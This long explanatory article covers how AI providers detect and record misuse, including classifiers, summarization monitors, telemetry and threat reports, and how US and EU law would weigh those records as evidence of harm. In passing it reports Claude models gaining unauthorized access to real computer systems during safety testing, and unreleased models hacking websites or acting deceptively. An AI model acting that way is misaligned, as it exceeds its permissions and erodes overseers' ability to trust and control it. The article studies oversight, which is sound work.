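# AI providers' misuse monitoring data as legal evidence of harm

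## How AI providers detect misuse and what they record

Misuse monitoring data is everything an AI provider records or publishes about harmful use of its models, from raw conversation logs to public reports. A provider here is a company that runs a model on its own servers and lets others use it, such as Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with ChatGPT, or Google with Gemini. People use the models through a chat application or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. In both cases, the request and the answer pass through the provider's systems, where software can check and store them.

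AI providers collect misuse records to find abusers and cut off their access. The records also matter to anyone who must later prove that a person or organization was harmed and that an AI model contributed, such as a plaintiff suing for damages or a regulator considering a fine. Each faces a different standard of proof, meaning how convinced the decision-maker must be. Whether the records can help depends a good deal on how providers create them.

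### From a flagged conversation to a ban

When a user repeatedly asks a chatbot for polite emails in a conference organizer's name, each asking the recipient to log in through a link, the first check is usually a classifier, a program that reads text and scores how likely it is to belong to a category such as fraud. Anthropic's classifiers examine users' requests and evaluate Claude's answers before or after delivery, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists other tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Both companies also act on reports from users.

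A high score is weak evidence of misuse, since real conference organizers ask for the same emails. The account's wider activity is better evidence of what the user is doing, but a busy account may produce thousands of messages, too many for a person to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method in which a model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries, and a reviewer reads the result. The Anthropic team built it for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, where a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to abuse. They presented it as early research, and Anthropic's investigators have since used it on live cases together with Clio, a tool that groups large numbers of conversations by theme.

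Some abuse is visible only across multiple exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played invented partners. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the scheme for making money.

People take over from the software at this point. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes its investigators' work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. They review the activity to understand what the user was doing and how, and where the evidence allows, they work out who is behind it. Their leads come from the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, from intelligence partners, and from openly available sources. An investigation of the conference emails might therefore also begin when an outside security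 firm sees one arrive and passes on the sender's address.

OpenAI's process is similar. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, explains that trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance." The reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Google also uses classifiers and protections inside the Gemini model, and disables malicious accounts.

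Sometimes the company then shares what it found. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. In phishing cases, AI companies more often give other companies indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a web address or a file fingerprint, that they can use to recognize the same attacker. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published some of these traces, gave Apple and Google details relevant to their app stores, and informed the other AI companies whose models the operators had used.

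A provider can complete this sequence without finding a victim. It bans users for breaking its rules, and it would rather do so before the first email goes out. A ban is therefore weak evidence of harm, even when it was the right decision.

### Four kinds of record

Four different products come out of this process, and they reach different readers.

**Telemetry** is the raw data that a provider's systems record automatically, such as prompts, outputs, account details, classifier scores and tool calls (the commands by which a model operates other software). OpenAI's developer documentation describes "abuse monitoring logs" that may hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days. Few people see telemetry, and OpenAI's reviewers have limited access under confidentiality rules. Governments can ask for user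 data through legal channels, and under US law an agency can also ask a provider to preserve data for 90 days. Anthropic notes that a preservation request does not itself oblige the company to disclose anything.

Providers have little or no telemetry for some uses of AI. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for business customers, the provider does not store prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated checks still run on each interaction, but staff cannot read the content afterwards. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires providers to report them. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only the category and severity of an alert. The customer holds the conversations, so an outsider who wanted them as evidence would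 have to get them from the customer.

Anthropic, by contrast, at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Anthropic is now introducing an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its developer sees no usage data and has no account to ban.

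Providers publish counts of enforcement actions as totals. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. It can ban an account for breaching its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, and the total does not separate fraudsters from people who logged in from an unsupported country. Anthropic also reported the number of reports it made to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for material on child sexual exploitation. The public sees only that total, 15,079, and not the reports themselves.

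**Threat reports** are a provider's published accounts of selected misuse cases that it investigated and stopped. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers eight months and seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it found. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers the October 2026 report. The public versions may leave out details that providers share privately with authorities and partners.

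Providers also write internal summaries of logged activity before they publish findings. For a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, Anthropic summarized each account's activity. Such a summary includes interpretation by a person or a model, so a court that wanted to know what the user typed would need the original log.

**Incident reports** are notices that a company sends to an authority about a specific harmful or dangerous event, either voluntarily or because a law requires it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws. The public may learn little unless the authority or the company releases more. Companies also voluntarily disclose incidents to the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during safety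 testing, after an outside contractor's test environment wrongly left the models connected to the internet. Incident reports and threat reports overlap only partly, since some incidents, like these three, involve no malicious user.

### Five steps from a prompt to an injury

What would any of these records have to show? Take a plain case of phishing, in which a person asks a chatbot to write an email that appears to come from a bank. The law is concerned here with realized harm, an injury or loss that has actually happened to an identifiable person, organization or group. To connect the chatbot with a harm of that kind, someone has to establish five things:

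1. **The request.** The person asked the chatbot for the email.
2. **The model's answer.** The chatbot wrote it, rather than refusing or producing something useless.
3. **Its use in the world.** The person sent that text, or something close to it, to a real recipient.
4. **The resulting injury.** The recipient believed the email, typed a password into a false page and lost money.
5. **The difference the AI made.** Without the chatbot the person would have sent no email, or fewer, or a clumsier one that the recipient would have deleted.

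The provider has direct records of the request and the answer, unless the customer has zero data retention. Once the user copies the text into a mail program, the provider has no record of the sending and no contact with the recipient. The last step is even harder to establish, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI's help, which no log can record. Telemetry can only provide clues, such as how skilled the user already was.

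One real case closely follows this outline. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that drafted phishing emails in several languages for targets including Taiwan's semiconductor industry and US universities. OpenAI had the requests and the drafts. Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, linked the accounts to activity outside ChatGPT, having tracked groups that behaved in the same way. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

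That is good evidence that an account holder was involved in phishing. It does not show that any particular ChatGPT draft was sent, and OpenAI identified no recipient who lost anything. OpenAI concluded that its model had added no new offensive capability and that the operators mainly gained speed and better language. That may well be correct, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and a claimant's lawyer would point out that better language makes phishing emails more convincing.

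### How a provider learns what happened next

Providers often do not know how a case ended unless they get information from outside the conversation. Anthropic published four cases in April 2025 and said it had not confirmed any real-world success in three of them: a tool for breaking into security cameras, a recruitment fraud and a piece of malware. The fourth was an influence operation on social media, where the results were partly public, and Anthropic could report that the operation had contact with tens of thousands of genuine accounts.

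Users are one source of information about what happens later. Criminal groups describe their business when they use chatbots for office work as well as for deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose staff had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim, including an estimate of how much more money they could extract. The entries suggested that the scam had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and workers may have misreported them to their supervisors.

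Users' reports can also be evidence against the model having contributed. The same document describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also mentioned AI models running on the organization's own machines, which leaves developers with no usage data to inspect. OpenAI learned of this use only because the user brought the reports to ChatGPT.

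Victims and partners are another source, and they usually provide better evidence of injury. In a second scam from OpenAI's report, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. OpenAI again had mostly the scammers' own claims about how much they took, but the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the scheme. Google is unusually well placed to get such evidence because organizations call in its security business, Mandiant, after a break-in, and Mandiant's investigators can examine the damaged systems directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's work and Gemini data.

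The third source, telemetry from agents, is newer. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, running a command, reading the result and then choosing the next command. The model needs each result before it can continue, so both commands and results pass through the provider's systems. If an agent sends phishing emails and watches for replies, the telemetry may contain the list of recipients and the first stolen password, whereas a chatbot's log would contain only a draft of the email.

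*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early large case, an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A year later, AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's threat report. In one of them, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers of a software company in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. The chatbot cases rarely include such exact figures. The theft itself also injures organizations that an investigator can identify, so the provider's records can reach the fourth step in a case like this.

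An agent's log does not record everything that follows from misuse. It may show that customer data was copied, but not that the data was later sold or what the customers lost. The log can also leave attackers' claims unproven. Attackers who targeted an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the charging of electric cars in people's homes, and Anthropic reported this as a claim. Attackers also divide their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more and more of the groups it stopped appeared to be using several companies' models. In the dating-app network, Claude held the conversations, other companies' models handled the pictures and suggested short replies, and hired people made the video calls, so Anthropic's logs covered only part of what a victim saw.

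## What regulators and courts require as proof of harm

A record that doesn't show an injury can still be enough for some legal purposes. A regulator needs almost no proof to demand a company's files, while a phishing victim who sues for stolen money must show that the money was taken and that the defendant is responsible. The proof agencies need to write rules and bring enforcement cases falls between these two levels, and for several of these actions they only need to show that harm is likely.

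The standard of proof and the facts that must be proved both vary from one legal act to the next. A higher standard does not necessarily mean that more facts must be proved. A criminal court must be all but certain of guilt, for example, but it can convict someone of fraud even if their emails deceived no one. In nearly every situation below, the agency, plaintiff or prosecutor carries the burden of proof, meaning that it has to do the convincing.

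### Opening an investigation and ordering documents

A US agency can open an investigation without proof. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated," or just to assure itself that nobody is violating it. The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, could therefore start investigating an AI provider because of a threat report, a news story or one user's complaint. It would not need to persuade anyone outside the agency at this stage.

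The FTC needs slightly more to order documents. It usually does so through a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it issues without asking a judge. The FTC must have reason to believe that the recipient may hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. If the recipient refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The judge checks that the inquiry falls within the agency's powers, that the demand is reasonably definite and that the material is relevant. A company that objects to the burden has to show that it is unreasonable. Neither side has to prove anything about actual or likely harm.

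On October 14, 2026, the FTC used this power to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the probe began in the summer of 2026 (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

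Malicious customers may be only a small part of this inquiry. Curi connects the inquiry with incidents in which the companies' unreleased models hacked websites or acted deceptively or aggressively during testing. A demand for documents on safeguarding practices could still cover classifier results and ban records, because providers use them to tell whether their safeguards work.

The latest reported step came on October 26, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. The FTC also planned to send demands to more organizations. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC can impose such burdens without having found that anyone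 suffered an injury. The reports describe an investigation ahead of possible litigation and mention no FTC complaint against either company.

### Making a rule

An agency that writes a rule for a whole industry is looking ahead, so it does not have to show that a particular person lost money. It does have to build a record of evidence that will survive a challenge in court. Many statutes require "substantial evidence," which the Supreme Court has defined as what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. This standard is fairly low. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Tjoflat placed it above "a mere scintilla" and below a preponderance, the amount that makes something more likely than not. Judges who review an agency's findings under this standard may have to uphold a finding that they would not have made themselves.

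The agency must still have evidence about the specific risk it is regulating. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of leukemia came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that because nobody had proved any level of a carcinogen safe, it should set the lowest level industry could feasibly reach.

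The Court struck the limit down. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk, rather than leave industry to prove that benzene was safe. The agency had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not." This is a preponderance test for whether a significant risk exists, and the risk itself can be far below 50 percent. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not count as significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, however, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it.

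Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

The benzene ruling interpreted one workplace safety statute, and other agencies work under statutes with different wording, some of which leaves more room for precaution. But if a court took a similar approach, a rule based on misuse monitoring data could be hard to defend. An estimate of risk needs a rate, such as the share of AI-written phishing emails that end in a theft. A threat report with a dozen striking cases cannot provide a rate, because it gives neither the number of similar attempts nor the outcome of most of them.

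The FTC must meet a different requirement when it makes rules. It may propose a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice only if it has already issued orders against that practice or has information indicating a widespread pattern. Monitoring data is better suited to showing such a pattern. Records from several providers showing the same kind of fraud, month after month, would be some evidence of a pattern among users. The FTC would still have to connect that pattern to the conduct of the companies it wants to regulate.

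A rule that restricts speech must also pass a constitutional test. *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) concerned a federal law that made cable companies carry local broadcast stations. The government argued that many stations would fail without the law. In the main opinion, Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural," and that the law will reduce them "in a direct and material way." The Court sent the case back because the record did not yet show that broadcasters were in serious danger. The case returned after about 18 months of further fact-finding, and the Court upheld the law five to four in 1997.

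A predicted harm can therefore count as "real" under *Turner*. In 1997 the majority accepted a prediction by Congress because substantial evidence supported it. The second half of the test, whether the law would reduce the harm, is probably harder for a law about AI misuse to meet. If a state forbids chatbots to answer certain questions but the same answers are easy to find with a search engine, the law may do little to reduce the harm, even if the harm is real. The last of the five steps of proof, the difference that the AI made, therefore matters here even though no victim is suing.

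*Turner* also applied a milder test, meant for laws that do not single out speech for its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied the strictest test to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state offered psychological studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression. The Court required a direct causal link and struck the law down. How far these tests apply to a chatbot depends on whether courts treat its output as protected speech, which is disputed.

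### Unfairness and the meaning of "likely"

An FTC enforcement case begins with a complaint, which the agency may issue when it has "reason to believe" that a company is engaging in an unfair or deceptive practice and that a case would be in the public interest. The trial can take place before an administrative law judge inside the agency or in a federal court, and the FTC's lawyers must show that their account is more likely true than not. If the case stays inside the agency, the commissioners hear the appeal, and a court reviewing their decision must accept their factual findings if evidence supports them.

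Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), the FTC can declare a practice unfair only if the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers," consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC does not have to identify a consumer who has already been harmed.

In the phishing example, the FTC would challenge the provider's own practice, perhaps its decision to run a model with weak fraud checks. It would argue that people who receive the emails never chose the chatbot and can hardly avoid the harm. The provider would point to the millions who use the same feature for ordinary letters, and the two sides would then argue over how much a better check would burden those users.

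*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) suggests that a provider's practice can "cause" an injury even when a criminal carries it out. Neovi ran a website that created and delivered checks without properly verifying that users controlled the bank accounts named on them, and fraudsters took advantage. A federal appeals court held the company responsible. Part of the evidence came from Neovi's own enforcement records, which showed that accounts it had frozen for fraud had produced about 155,000 checks with a face value of more than $400 million. That is quite close to using an AI provider's ban data as evidence of harm. The comparison is limited because a phishing draft is still several steps away from an injury, while a forged check draws on somebody's account as soon as a bank accepts it.

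The LabMD litigation tested how probable harm must be to count as "likely". LabMD was a medical laboratory that tested for cancer. Around 2005, against company policy, someone installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file to a file-sharing network with two to five million people on it at any one time. The file contained the personal details of 9,300 people, including social security numbers and codes for laboratory tests. In 2008 Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

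The FTC issued its complaint against LabMD in 2013. The administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that the company's poor security caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners reversed him in July 2016. They held that disclosing medical information was itself an injury and that the exposure of the file was likely to cause more. The law firm Cooley's *FTC Commissioners Find LabMD's Failure to Implement Data Security Practices "Unfair"* (2016) notes that no consumer had reported an injury in the years since.

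The commissioners reached this result partly by lowering the threshold. The administrative law judge had read "likely" as "probable," but the commissioners read it as a "significant risk." In effect, they multiplied the chance of an injury by its gravity, so a very serious injury could count even if it was improbable. They relied on an older case against the tractor maker International Harvester. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision*, they took it to establish that failing to warn of a risk below 0.001 percent could be unfair where the result might be death or disfigurement. That small figure, though, was based on known accidents in which fuel fires had burned tractor drivers.

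In November 2016, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order at LabMD's request while the company appealed. The blogger Dissent (2016) reproduced the main passages of the ruling in *Court grants stay in FTC v. LabMD*. The judges looked at the same dictionaries as the FTC but did not think that "likely" could reasonably cover "something that has a low likelihood." They also doubted whether a purely intangible harm was enough, quoting the FTC's 1980 policy statement that emotional impact would not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

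That was a preliminary ruling, and the final one in 2018 left the question open. Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's practices were unfair, but threw out the order because no court could properly enforce it. The order required LabMD to run a reasonable security program without naming any specific act the company had to stop.

The FTC can therefore still argue that a small chance of grave injury is enough, but an AI company would cite the 2016 ruling in response, and the FTC might well lose in the Eleventh Circuit. Its case would be stronger if it could show a high chance of injury. In LabMD, the FTC said its lawyers had proved that both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm were high, so it did not strictly need the looser reading. Telemetry could help show a high chance of injury if it recorded a model writing thousands of usable phishing emails for accounts that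 other companies had tied to real attacks. It could also help the FTC write a more specific order than the one the court rejected in LabMD. If logs showed which check failed, and how often, the FTC could name a particular practice and order the provider to stop it.

### Deception needs no injury

Section 45(n) applies only to unfairness claims. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. At trial, the FTC again has to show that its case is "more likely than not" true, but it does not have to prove that the deception injured anyone.

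This makes deception the easier theory to prove from a provider's records. If a company advertises that its chatbot refuses to help with fraud, and its own logs show the chatbot regularly helping, the first two steps of proof may be almost the whole case. The FTC can compare what the company told the public with what it knew. In its 2026 demands, the agency asked for both marketing materials and incident documents, which would suit such a comparison, but it has not announced which theory it is pursuing. On the day the FTC sent the demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety.

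An administrative case at the FTC usually ends in an order to stop the conduct, with no fine. The U.S. Code provides for penalties if the company then breaks the order. Penalties can also apply to a company that knowingly violates an FTC rule, or that does something it actually knows the FTC has already condemned in an order against someone else.

### The European Union's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, its own sequence of powers over general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these powers apply from August 2, 2026.

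Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, but it does not have to suspect a violation. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if the panel explains why it needs the information. A request could cover misuse records if they are relevant to a provider's duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

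Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints, to evaluate a model directly. The AI Office may do this when the information from Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risks" from the most capable models. The scientific panel can prompt a systemic-risk evaluation by sending an alert, which it may do when it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

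Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk."

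The Act does not define a "serious and substantiated concern." "Substantiated" must at least rule out a bare suspicion, and a "concern" is weaker than proof that something has happened. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on matters such as public health and security, so foreseeable harm is enough. The concern must come out of an evaluation, so misuse records are not enough by themselves, though they may be a reason to open an evaluation and evaluators may use them. Oddly, the Act requires such a concern for measures that reduce a risk but not for withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate." A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal, the harsher measure, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate.

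### Damages and criminal convictions

A person who sues an AI provider for damages has to prove every part of the claim, usually to the standard of "more likely than not." In an ordinary negligence case, that includes proving that an actual loss occurred and that the provider's conduct caused it. Some remedies require stronger proof. In California, for example, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence.

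Likely harm is generally not enough for damages. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) contrasts with LabMD on this point. TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could sue for damages over the false alerts in federal court. The errors about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the Court held that a risk of future harm that never came about was not a concrete injury. A court can order a company to stop conduct that is likely to cause injury, but that is a different remedy from damages. State courts can allow more people to sue, although a plaintiff seeking damages there would still need to have suffered a loss.

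Before trial, a lawsuit must meet a lower threshold, which may matter as much in practice. To survive a motion to dismiss in federal court, a plaintiff must allege facts that make the claim plausible, which requires more than a mere possibility of misconduct. If the case proceeds, the plaintiff can demand the provider's internal records. Public evidence too weak to win at trial may therefore be enough to let a plaintiff obtain telemetry that could prove the claim.

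In a criminal misuse case, the defendant will usually be the user, and the prosecution must prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt. Whether those elements include harm depends on the crime. Homicide requires a death. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud, intent to defraud and an electronic communication that furthers the scheme. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that the government need not show that a victim relied on the lie or lost money. A log of someone asking for a fake bank email could therefore be strong evidence of intent, but it would be weak support for a civil claim against the provider. The civil standard of proof is much lower, but the claimant has to prove an injury and its cause.

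### Admissible evidence can still be too weak

A court first decides which items of evidence it may consider (admissibility), then whether those items together meet the standard of proof (sufficiency). The test for relevance in US federal courts is easy to meet, because an item is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The official notes to the rule use the phrase "A brick is not a wall" to explain that an item can be relevant without being enough to prove the case.

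A chatbot log might easily qualify as relevant evidence, even if it proves only part of the case. The party offering it must also satisfy the rules on authentication, which concern whether the log is what it appears to be, and on hearsay, which restrict the use of statements made outside court. If the judge admits the log, it may prove beyond dispute that an account holder asked for a phishing email on a certain day and received one. But if the plaintiff has nothing to connect that email with the theft at issue, the judge can still end the case before the jury deliberates, because no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on that evidence.

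A judge may exclude a threat report, even one that describes the whole chain from prompt to theft, because nobody who investigated the case is there to testify. This is less of a problem elsewhere. In its own hearings, the FTC allows hearsay that appears reliable. EU courts weigh most evidence freely, and an agency that is opening an investigation or writing a rule can consult any source. A regulator may therefore be able to use a published report years before a jury can.

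The table applies these requirements to the phishing example. Each row covers one legal use, with its standard in brackets, and the cells show what the party with the burden must establish at each of the five steps.

| Legal use | Request | Model's answer | Use in the world | Injury | Difference the AI made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation (suspicion) | No | No | No | No | No |
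| Ordering documents from a provider (relevance) | No | No | No | No | No |
| FTC rule against an unfair practice (substantial evidence) | A widespread pattern | A widespread pattern | Likely use is enough | Likely injury is enough | The practice must be at least a likely cause |
| Law restricting speech, under *Turner* (real harm) | In general | In general | In general | Past harm or a well-supported prediction | Yes, since the law must reduce the harm |
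| FTC order against unfairness (more likely than not) | Typical cases | Typical cases | Likely use is enough | Likely injury is enough, if substantial | The provider's practice must be at least a likely cause |
| FTC order against deception (more likely than not) | Only if the company's claim concerned it | Only if the company's claim concerned it | No | No | No |
| EU measures to reduce a risk (serious and substantiated concern) | No | What the model can do, shown by evaluation | Foreseeable use is enough | Foreseeable harm is enough | The risk must come from the model's capabilities |
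| Damages from the provider for negligence (more likely than not) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, an actual loss | Yes |
| Convicting the user of wire fraud (beyond reasonable doubt) | Helps to prove intention | Helps to prove intention | An electronic communication that furthers the scheme | No | No |

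## Account logs as proof of what a user did

A single account's log is the strongest evidence a provider holds, especially for the first two steps of proof, the request and the model's answer. Each entry has a timestamp, and the provider's systems usually recorded it before anyone was considering a lawsuit.

In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence make it fairly easy to authenticate a raw log and overcome a hearsay objection to it. A classifier's score or an AI-written summary of the same conversation is harder to admit. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

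### Getting the raw log admitted

Suppose the victim of the fake bank email sues the sender, and her lawyer has the log of the sender's chatbot account. Under Rule 901(a), the lawyer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the lawyer says it is. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, calls this a "low standard of admissibility" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

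The lawyer could call one of the provider's engineers to explain how the system records conversations, but in most cases she can use a written certificate instead. Under Rule 902(11), the person in charge of a company's records can certify that the company made and kept them in the ordinary course of business. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that the electronic system that generated the records produces accurate results. For copies, Rule 902(14) lets an examiner certify that the hash values, or digital fingerprints, of the original and the copy match. The lawyer must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material before trial.

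Sometimes the only copy of a conversation is a screenshot from the user's phone, which is much easier to fake than an account log. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which a person was indicted because of fabricated audiovisual material that an informant gave the government. The government later dropped the case. Nobody has established that AI produced the material. Disputes over alleged deepfakes still seem rare in federal courts. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in 2026, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake.

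Furman's committee has nevertheless drafted a rule, 901(c), to hold in reserve. A party who alleges that an item of evidence was fabricated with AI would first have to produce some evidence of the fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. If the dispute were about a screenshot of a chat, the provider's log would be the obvious way to settle it.

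Much of a chat log is not hearsay, because an out-of-court statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove that it is true. An instruction such as "Write an email from First Bank" is neither true nor false, and a lawyer offers it only to show that the user gave it. The chatbot's answer is not hearsay either, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts.

Some prompts assert facts. If the user typed "I sent it to 400 people yesterday," the victim can use that against the user, because Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use an opponent's own statements. Using it against the provider to prove that 400 emails went out is harder. Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, covers records that a company regularly makes at the time of the events, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. The log fits this description as a record of what the account sent and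 when. But the exception normally covers only information from people who report as part of the business, and a customer's statement comes from outside it. For example, figures from the scam workers who had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims would be good evidence against the scam's operators but doubtful evidence against OpenAI.

Notes and emails written by a provider's staff are easier to use against the provider than for it. A reviewer might note that an account "is running a bank fraud," or a manager might discuss the account in an email. Rule 801(d)(2) also covers employees' statements about matters within their jobs, so the victim could offer the note against the provider even if the reviewer had never seen the fraud. If the provider sued the user and wanted to rely on the same note, it would probably need the business records exception. The judge could exclude the note if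 the circumstances suggested it was untrustworthy, for instance because staff wrote it with the lawsuit in mind.

### Why scores and summaries are harder to admit

Suppose a classifier gave the conversation about the bank email a fraud score of 0.97. If a party offers that score to prove that the user was committing fraud, it is close to an expert's opinion, but from a program that nobody can cross-examine. Under Rule 702, a party offering an expert's opinion must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

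Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. In an invented but plausible example, 100 conversations in a million are attempts at bank fraud, and the classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That is about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A jury that heard only "0.97 for fraud" would think the flag was much more reliable than that.

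It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to a score offered without expert testimony. Furman explains that the rule applies when an expert relies on an AI system's output to reach a conclusion. It does not clearly apply when a party files the output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), or presents it through a witness who only "pressed the button." A certificate can establish that the score came from the provider's system, but not that the score was right.

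An AI-written summary has the same problem, and the model's interpretation may even include a conclusion such as "the user intended to deceive bank customers." Rule 1006 allows parties to summarize records too long to examine conveniently in court, but the other side must be able to inspect the originals, so a party can't rely on the rule if the provider has deleted the conversations. An investigator can still use a summary to find the 20 prompts that matter, and a party can then offer those prompts as evidence.

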